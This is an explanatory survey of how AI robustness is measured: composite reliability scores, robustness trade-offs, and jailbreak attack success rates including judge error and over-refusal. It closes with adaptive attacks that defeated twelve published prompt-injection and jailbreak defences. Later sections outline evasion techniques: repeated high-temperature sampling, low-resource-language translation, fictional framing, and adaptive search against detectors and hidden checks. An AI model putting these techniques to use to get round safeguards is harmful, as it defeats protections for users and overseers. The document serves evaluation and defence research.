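If improving one kind of robustness usually improved the others, a single test could replace the rest. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) examined this in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, using more than 500 image classifiers. Each classifier identified animal species, classified land use from satellite images, or detected cancer in microscope images of tissue. For the cancer task, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on images from other hospitals, so effective robustness would be hard to use for that task.

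Each model received five scores, normally between 0 and 1:

- accuracy on images like those in its training data
- the share of that accuracy it kept when the data changed, averaged over three changes
- the share it kept under attack, using the same set of attacks as RobustBench but with smaller changes to the images
- *calibration*, meaning how closely its stated confidence matched how often it was right
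- *out-of-distribution detection*, meaning how well it could flag images it was never meant to handle, such as a satellite photograph sent to a cancer detector

The *holistic reliability score* is a weighted average of the five. Corso and colleagues used equal weights, but said the application should determine the weights.

The five scores were largely independent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that funded the study, reports that almost every change to training improved only one of them. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped when the data changed slightly, but did not clearly help calibration. This suggests that developers can improve one property without damaging another, but it also means that properties nobody measured may not have improved. CSET concluded that it would be a mistake to write a single technical specification or test procedure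 for reliability.

Some methods did improve several scores together. The most promising was *fine-tuning*, in which developers take a model already trained on a large general dataset and train it further on the task. According to CSET, this raised the holistic score by more than 10% compared with training from scratch, mainly by improving robustness, though ordinary accuracy fell slightly. The lead author's own summary (Corso, 2023) is slightly more favourable, reporting that the best fine-tuned models improved on all five scores in the animal task. Combining several different models also helped. CSET adds that the best results came from models first trained on images paired with text, which fits with Taori and colleagues' finding about varied data. But this evidence covers only three image tasks, and a developer who fine-tunes a model still has to measure each property to know whether it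 improved.

The holistic score can also mislead when each of its parts looks reasonable. Suppose that every test set has equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images, and that a program ignores the image and always answers "cancer" with 50% confidence. Its accuracy is 0.5. No change or attack can alter its answer, so it scores 1 on both kinds of robustness. It is right half the time, which matches its confidence, so it scores 1 for calibration. It scores 0.5 for spotting unsuitable images, the same as guessing. Its average is 0.8. A real detector with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.80 would average only 0.74, so a company that cared only about the average could prefer the useless program. Corso and colleagues tested no program like this, but they do warn that the average loses detail.

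### When two kinds of robustness conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that for some tasks, scores for robustness to different kinds of change can't rise together, whereas independent scores could.

Their proof uses an artificial task in which the input is a list of numbers and the label $y$ is either +1 or −1. The first number usually equals the label. Each of the other $d$ numbers is mostly noise, drawn from a bell curve centred on $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small. One of these weak numbers is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of thousands of them predicts it well.

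One attacker is allowed to change every number by up to $2\eta$, which is enough to move the centre of every weak number from one side of zero to the other but hardly affects the first number. A second attacker is allowed to change the numbers by a total of 2, which is enough to turn the first number from +1 into −1. With 10,000 weak numbers and $\eta = 0.02$, reversing all the weak numbers would take a total change of 400, far above the second attacker's limit of 2.

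A classifier that relies on the first number resists the first attacker but fails against the second, and one that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. Every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

Real data are much more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such results do not prove that the problem is inevitable in practice. They found a milder conflict in experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained a model to resist small changes to every colour value. When attacked with such changes, it labelled 71.0% of images correctly. Its average accuracy across that attack and another that limited the total change was 44.9%. It withstood both attacks on only 16.4% of images. All three figures correctly describe the same model, and a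 vendor could advertise any of them as its robustness.

Training against both attacks raised the last figure to 61.1%. It could have reached 66.2% if the two kinds of robustness had not conflicted, so the conflict lowered it by about five points.

Even a test that requires a model to withstand each attack separately can overstate its robustness. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 model on small colour changes and on small rotations and shifts. It withstood both attacks, applied separately, on 65.7% of images. When they combined weaker versions of the two attacks, the figure fell to 56.0%. A sign reader that works in snow and on tilted signs may therefore still fail on a tilted sign in the snow.

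### Choosing the weights

Suppose system A scores 90 under noise and 40 under attack, while system B scores 70 and 65. With equal weights, A averages 65 and B averages 67.5, so B leads. If noise has weight $w$ and attacks have weight $1-w$, the scores are

$$A = 90w + 40(1-w), \qquad B = 70w + 65(1-w)$$

A is ahead when $45w > 25$, that is, when noise has more than about 56% of the weight. A small change in the weights reverses the result, even though neither system's behavior has changed.

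The right weights depend on how people will use the system and how much harm its errors will do, so testing A and B can't determine them. Suppose a car's sign reader meets 1,000 noisy images and 10 attacked images a day. An error on a noisy image causes 1 unit of harm on average, because the car usually gets another look at the sign, and an error on an attacked image causes 50. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, A makes 100 errors on noisy images and 6 on attacked ones, which causes 400 units of harm. B makes 300 and 3.5, which causes 475, so A is the better choice. If an error on an attacked image causes 100 units of harm instead, A's total is 700 and B's is 650, so B is better.

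This calculation weights each condition by its frequency multiplied by the harm of an error. Engineers can estimate the frequency of noise from driving records. The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate, because a rare trick may become common once people learn that it fools the car. Assessing the harm of an error also involves a moral judgement, particularly when the company that chooses the weights is not the one that gets hurt.

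Which attacks should count at all also depends on what the system is used for. CSET notes that deliberate tampering is typically less of a concern in medical imaging than in content moderation, where people have an obvious reason to try to fool the model.

### An averaged score for medical AI

Averaged robustness scores have also reached more recent models. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions were multiple-choice medical problems from two journals, NEJM and JAMA, each with one or more images. Five stress tests fed into the score. GPT-5's results show how they worked:

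| Stress test | What changed | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing the image from all questions | Fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM and from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA |
| 2 | Removing the image from 175 questions that clinicians agreed require it | 37.7%, when guessing would give 20% |
| 3 | Shuffling the answer options, with no image | Fell from 37.7% to 32.0% |
| 4 | Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones | Fell from 37.7% to 20.0% without the image, and rose from 66.3% to 90.9% with it |
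| 5 | Swapping the image so that a different option becomes correct | Fell from 83.3% to 51.7% |

Gu and colleagues concluded that high benchmark scores partly reflect shortcuts, such as memorised associations between questions and answers. They also acknowledged that the swapped images in the fifth test may simply have been harder. Developers have since released newer models, so the percentages may be out of date, but the way the score combines them is still instructive.

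For each test, Gu and colleagues calculate a fragility $f_i$ between 0 and 1, based mostly on how much accuracy changes. The robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(1-f_i)$$

Putting their published results into this formula gives about 0.95 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for both o3 and o4-mini, 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They excluded the sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, from the shuffling test because its outputs were consistently meaningless. GPT-4o scores highest, but it was the least accurate of these five models. With the image present, it answered 46.3% of the 175 questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for GPT-5.

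GPT-4o got a perfect mark on two tests for different reasons, but both marks count equally in the mean. In the second test, it often refused to answer without the image, which Gu and colleagues suggest may be appropriate caution. In the fifth, it answered 36.7% of questions correctly with the original images and 41.7% with the swapped ones. Its accuracy didn't fall, but it was low to begin with.

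The first two tests also reward opposite behaviour. The first counts any loss of accuracy without the image as fragility, whereas the second counts better-than-chance accuracy without it as fragility. A sensible model would do badly without the image on a question that truly needs it, so it would lose marks on the first test and earn full marks on the second. GPT-4o had the largest drop on the NEJM questions in the first test, at 29.6 points, probably in part because of the same refusals.

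The fourth test has a similar problem. Nearly a third of its fragility score comes from how much a model that can see the image improves when the wrong options are made irrelevant. A good doctor would probably improve too, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. The test also weights its components 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so an overall score that gives the five tests equal weight still depends on other weighting decisions.

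In a sixth stress test, which examined the models' explanations, the models supported some correct answers with false reasoning, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. The score leaves this test out, but a hospital that wanted doctors to check the model's reasoning would need that result more than the mean.

### Composite scores and their alternatives

Composite scores are still useful for some purposes. A team with 500 candidate models cannot study each one closely, but it can use a rough average to pick 20 for further testing. A public buyer may have to choose one bidder by a rule announced in advance, and published weights are easier to challenge than an official's private impression. Researchers can also use a composite to track progress over time, as long as the tests and weights stay fixed. Corso and colleagues used theirs to look for training methods that help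 across several tasks. This was reasonable because nobody was going to deploy a model based on the average alone.

These uses work best when a wrong ranking is easy to correct. A team that screens out a good model loses some time. But a buyer who chooses system A for its average and installs it where attackers are common gets a product that fails 60% of the time under attack.

There are several other ways to report the same results. A *profile* lists every score separately. A *worst-category* score keeps only the lowest, and a *minimum threshold* sets a pass mark for each category. They give different answers for A and B:

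| Rule | Result for A (90 and 40) and B (70 and 65) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | B leads, 67.5 to 65 | A strong result can hide a weak one |
| Profile | Neither leads on both | The buyer still has to choose |
| Worst category | B leads, 65 to 40 | One very hard test can decide every score |
| At least 60 in each category | Only B passes | Someone has to justify the 60 |
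| At least 80 under noise and 35 under attack | Only A passes | Someone has to justify both numbers |

In a NIST workshop talk, *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models*, the IBM researcher Chen (2021) proposed levels instead, like those for self-driving cars. Level 1 covers performance on fixed test sets with natural or random changes. Level 2 covers worst-case attacks of one type, and level 3 covers several types. Level 4 is robustness that does not depend on particular inputs. Levels are easy to communicate, but they suggest that a system at level 2 has also mastered level 1. That may not hold, since Taori and colleagues found that resistance to attacks barely correlated with robustness to new photographs. An assessor would have to test every level separately and refuse level 2 to any system that failed level 1.

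Minimum thresholds are probably the best choice when a failure in one category could cause serious harm, because a high score in another category cannot make up for it. The right threshold depends on the use. Corso and colleagues point out that aviation requirements can be as strict as one failure in a billion hours, while some medical uses allow far more failures because the alternative treatment is also risky. Thresholds also need a margin for measurement error, since a system that scores 61 on one set of photographs might score 58 on another.

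A buyer can combine these methods by setting minimums, then ranking the systems that pass by a weighted average, and publishing the full profile so that others can apply their own weights. If the minimums were 85 under noise and 60 under attack, neither A nor B would qualify, and the buyer would have to look for a third system or use none. An average alone could not have led to that decision, because it ranks the systems without showing whether any is good enough.

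## What does an attack success rate measure?

An *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met. Almost every paper on jailbreaks or prompt injection reports one, according to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026). Unlike robust accuracy, ASR doesn't require a measure of distance between inputs, so it works for free-form text. Researchers use it to rank chatbots by safety and attacks by strength, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often doesn't support these rankings, because the rates mean different things or don't measure what they are supposed to.

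### How testers produce the rate

A tester starts with a list of harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing website. Each request is one goal. An attack method rewrites the request or changes the system's settings, and the system answers. A judge then labels the answer a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or a chatbot with written instructions. Finally, a counting rule turns the labels into one result per request. A common rule is

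$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests with at least one successful answer in } K \text{ attempts}}{\text{all requests}}$$

Changing the requests, the attack, the settings, the judge or the counting rule can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

The counting rule is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a tester tries ten requests five times each, and the judge labels eight of the 50 answers, from four different requests, as successes. The attack succeeded on 16% of attempts but 40% of requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three formulas that researchers have used for the ASR: the average over all attempts, the share of requests where any attempt succeeds, and the share where any variant of the attack succeeds.

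A fourth version reports the success rate of the single variant that works on the most requests. If one variant succeeds on requests 1 to 3 out of ten and another on requests 4 to 6, this rate is 30%, but an attacker who tries both variants succeeds on 60% of requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern in two families of attack. A developer who fixes only the variant behind the reported rate could leave the system vulnerable to other variants on other requests.

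### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. Statisticians call the quantity they want to know the *estimand* and the number they calculate from the data the *estimate*.

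An ASR is also an estimate. To say what it estimates, a tester needs a threat model with three parts: a standard for success $s$, a population of harmful requests $\mathcal{D}$, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. For a single attempt, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P), P) = 1\big]$$

where $P$ is a request drawn from the population and $L(P)$ is the system's answer to it. The standard $s$ is an ideal ruling, such as the one an expert on the company's policy would give. In practice, the tester has only a list of requests in place of the population and an imperfect judge in place of the standard.

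Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means the estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second is *measurement validity*, which means each ASR accurately reflects its estimand.

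Running the same test on both systems doesn't guarantee validity. If one developer trained its model on the test requests, the test measures something different for that model than for the other. A precisely defined estimand can also be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

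### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding on a particular request each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $K$ times in a row is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 392.

The number 392 comes from a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. On a chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a well-known alternative, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for 500 steps to find a string of characters to add to each request, and Huang and colleagues then generated one answer per request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples eight answers under each of 49 settings, for a total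 of 392 per request. A scoring model picks the most promising answer, and the judge evaluates only that one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model, instead of having the judge check for any success, lowers the rate only modestly. The 0.89 is therefore close to the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 0.31 is the chance of success in a single attempt, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

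A developer may care more about a best-of-392 rate than a single-attempt rate, because an attacker who can retry freely gets all 392 chances. But it is a mistake to compare the two and credit the difference to the attack method.

The formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its ASR is 20% after one attempt or 49. A second model has a 20% chance of complying with each request on each attempt. Its ASR is also 20% after one attempt, but almost 100% after 49. Putting the average of 20% into the formula would give the wrong answer for the first model. The formula also fails if the attacker learns from each refusal, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

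Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the single-attempt ASR stayed around 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests, but also reduced the number of requests with practically no chance of success.

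Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repetition alone could match sophisticated attacks. In 2024, Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but had tried each unaltered request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at a temperature of 2.0, and the ASR was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so their results aren't directly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers.

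A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models. They sent 50 unaltered requests to the same Llama 2 model. None succeeded with one attempt each, but with 100 attempts each, 50% succeeded according to a judge built on Qwen3, another open model, and about 42% according to an informal manual check. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing if a user repeats the request. These models are small and old, so the percentages don't apply to current products, but the effect of repetition could appear in any system that answers partly at random.

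Changing the limits placed on attacks can even reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional scene. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the fictional scene only one. With at most five answers each, the fictional scene led by 66% to 16%. But this change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks that generate the same number of answers can also require very different amounts of computing.

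### Errors by the judge

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger difference in success rate when they changed the judge. One of their eight attacks translates each request into a language with little text online and translates the answer back. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% according to a program that searches for refusal phrases, the highest of the eight, but only 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge, the lowest. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker.

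A judge can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected result for single attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

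Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but it misses more real successes on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference.

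A tester who knows both error rates for each system can reverse the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives 0.5 for both systems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* suggest a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back real successes that the judge missed. In the example, it gives 0.38 for A and 0.45 for B, so both results are too low and the systems still look different.

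Real judges do produce such reversals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, and 83.5% of the successes it reported were real. When three chatbots were used as judges, 81% to 94% of the successes they reported were real, but the best caught 65% of the real successes and the worst caught only 6%, few enough to make almost any system look safe.

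A judge's accuracy can also look good because most attacks fail. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. One set had 330 answers, of which 73 were successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, was right on 85.5% of the 330 answers, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. A program that labelled every answer a failed attack would have been right on 77.9%.

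The best of the six, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It judged 95.2% of that set correctly, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. Mu notes that each set came from researchers who had also built one of the judges, so a set may reflect its makers' assumptions. JADES still came first on both sets, including the one made by a rival judge's developers.

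Even a low error rate becomes a problem when an attack makes many attempts, because the repeated-attempts formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers. If its errors are independent, then over 50 attempts it will accept at least one answer for $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%, of requests, even if no answer was harmful. At JADES's rate of 3.9%, the figure would be 86%. JADES's actual figure would probably be lower, because the 3.9% comes from a set that excludes outright refusals, and refusals are easier to label.

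*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in practice. It compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that four models gave under five attacks, and the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. An attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request benefited especially from false positives. The sample was hard to judge, however, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test.

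The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if the model was willing to help, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Nguyen and colleagues instead used a Qwen3 judge, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Either definition can be reasonable, but one measures willingness and the other usefulness, so a better judge wouldn't make the two attack success rates comparable.

### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

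An ASR can also mislead when the list includes requests that models comply with even without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests based on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google, ten for each of 16 categories. Without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One in the adult content category asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid a chatbot from explaining that. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, and found that complying would clearly break it for one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something,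 such as write campaign material, without giving enough detail to do it. Chu and colleagues had concluded that political requests got the highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80, despite OpenAI's ban. Because so few of those requests clearly called for a banned response, that result doesn't show that the ban was failing.

Harmless requests in a test set can greatly inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose 40 of 100 test requests are actually harmless. A system correctly answers all 40 and refuses 57 of the 60 harmful ones. Its ASR is 43%, although it answered only 5% of the harmful requests. A developer who tried to lower the ASR would mostly be teaching the system to refuse harmless requests.

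Comparisons between topics have a related weakness. A system may have a higher ASR for adult content than for crime only because the adult content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of requests came from what people ask the deployed system, because the rates would then describe its behaviour in use.

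Even experts may disagree about what is harmful, because it depends on the product. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard that the company retired in January 2025, ranked models by their violations on 1,000 prompts. The company acknowledged that sexual role-play might be acceptable in a companion app but not on another platform. The same answer could therefore count as a successful attack in one product but not in another.

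### Refusing too much

A system that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, but it is useless. Refusing harmless requests is called *over-refusal*, and a test that contains only harmful requests cannot detect it. Testers therefore also need to measure how often the system refuses requests it should answer.

*FORTRESS*, a benchmark by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), measures both. It has 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For example, one adversarial prompt is about repeating a famous 1950 robbery with modern technology, and its harmless pair asks for an account of the original. The pairing reveals when a system blocks a whole subject, because it will do well on the adversarial prompt and badly on the harmless one.

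For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the tested model's response contains particular harmful details. Three AI models answer each question, and the majority decides. If two of five questions get a "yes", the response scores 40 out of 100. The *average risk score* is the mean over all the prompts, so it measures how much harmful detail the responses contain, not how many attacks succeed. A score of 50 could mean that every response contained half of the harmful details, or that half the responses contained all of them and the rest contained none. The *over-refusal score* is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses.

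Knight and colleagues tested 26 models, all now more than a year old. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |
| A system that refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. o1 was only slightly riskier and refused about a quarter as many. Whether the lower risk is worth the extra refusals depends on the use. Knight and colleagues also calculated the risk score for an attacker who chooses the most vulnerable model for each prompt. It was 89.0, higher than for any single model, so a low score for one product doesn't protect the public if the attacker can switch to another.

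Scale AI's *Fortress*, the benchmark's online leaderboard, uses about 1,010 adversarial prompts, including a private set, so its scores differ slightly from those in the paper. It shows over-refusal in brackets but ranks models by risk score alone, so a system that refused everything would come first.

The harmless prompts also need to resemble harmful ones, because a model that answers questions about cooking may still refuse a chemistry teacher's question. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) therefore uses several sets of such prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the paired design to 1,235 adversarial tasks in English and Korean. A low refusal rate isn't a good result by itself either, so *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

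A defence can also make answers worse without causing refusals. Over-refusal tests would miss this, because a vague or shortened answer still counts as an answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes a common check in which an AI judge compares the defended model's answers to ordinary questions with those of a reference model.

### What a report needs to state

A comparable rate takes more than a percentage. An adequate statement might read as follows, with invented numbers:

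> We drew 200 requests at random from those that our policy forbids the system to answer. The attack obtained specific, usable help on 46% of them within ten attempts per request at a temperature of 0.8, and a person confirmed at least one success for each request counted. The automated judge detected 90% of the real successes in a labelled sample from this system. Sending each request unaltered ten times succeeded for 21% of them. The system refused 6% of 200 matched harmless requests.

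The fourth sentence describes a *matched baseline*, in which the unaltered requests get as many attempts as the attack. Without it, a reader cannot tell how much of the 46% is due to the attack and how much to repetition. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting the rate at several numbers of attempts, since the ranking of two attacks may depend on how many attempts the tester makes.

A full report would add details that another team needs to repeat the test:

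- the exact versions of the model and the judge, with their settings and instructions
- what the attacker could see or change, and whether the attacker developed the attack on the same requests
- when each search stopped, and how the tester chose which answers to judge
- whether the judge also guided the attack, because an attack can learn to please a judge without getting real help
- the judge's error rates for each system and each attack, measured against human labels
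- how much the results vary when someone repeats the whole test

An attack success rate is also less precise when the test is small. With 50 randomly chosen requests and an observed rate of 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should keep detailed records, because without them they often can't correct a rate afterwards. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing records were not enough.

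Some testing needs none of this because it isn't meant to measure a rate. In *red teaming*, people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its faults. One successful jailbreak proves that a fault exists, however many other attempts fail, and the developer can start fixing it. Chouldechova and colleagues call such results a kind of "existence proof" and note that they can also reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. Finding no faults doesn't show that the system is safe, and the number found also depends on the red team's skill and time. But testers can use the faults found to choose which requests to include when they later try to measure a rate.

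## Why do systems that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

A developer must choose a design before releasing a system, and attackers can then study that design for as long as they like. Suppose the maker of the sign reader retrains the program until it withstands ten sticker positions that fooled earlier models. The attack success rate on those ten positions is now 0%, which is correct as a measure of resistance to past attacks. But an attacker who buys the car can try the other 90 positions, watch how the program responds and move the sticker accordingly.

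An *adaptive attack* is designed or adjusted to defeat the particular defence under test. Researchers who study image classifiers learned to insist on testing with such attacks after many defences had failed. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) both broke defences from leading conferences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that such defences regularly fall to variants of simple, known attacks. Gradient masking was a typical cause of these failures.

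### Advice from research on images

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes robustness as a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no permitted attack gets past it. Random testing is a poor way to check this because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for directly. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

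Anyone who proposes a defence should therefore try as hard as possible to break it. This requires working out why existing attacks fail and how an attacker would change them. Running published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences.

The evaluator should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the 19th century. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a password, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Random noise qualifies if the system draws it afresh for each image. If the system instead adds the same random number to every output, an attacker can find that number by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

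An attack used to test a defence also has to stay within the limits the defence is meant to handle. If a defence is said to withstand changes up to an $\ell_2$ size of 1.5, an attack that makes larger changes doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model partly because, without one, nobody can say what result would prove the defence wrong.

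### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say that most work on language models has ignored these lessons. Many papers test a defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one.

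The defences work in different ways. Some add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some place a separate detector around the model, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The attacks came from four families:

- methods that use the model's gradients
- reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward
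- search programs that keep the best attempts and vary them
- people, in a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the methods they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For example, the developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools such as a calendar and a messaging app. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

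Results for two models on 80 AgentDojo cases show how badly a fixed test can mislead:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
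| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence at all. A vendor could have added a useless product to that model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%. Under the adaptive search, PromptGuard made no difference on this model, while Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search would also achieve high rates against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't run one.

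PIGuard gave the most protection on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard installed, compared with 74% without it.

The tests of MELON also show how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model repeats any of its actions. On Llama 3.3, an open model, an attack search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this check and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

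### What the twelve results can support

Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ, and they warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by automated judges are unlikely to explain the results.

The attackers were deliberately given ample computing power, because the aim was to find out whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if an attacker can overcome it by running a cluster of ordinary processors for 24 hours. This standard is reasonable for a system that guards something valuable, but too strict for judging whether a defence is worth installing. The same paper accepts that detectors are useful against unsophisticated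 attackers.

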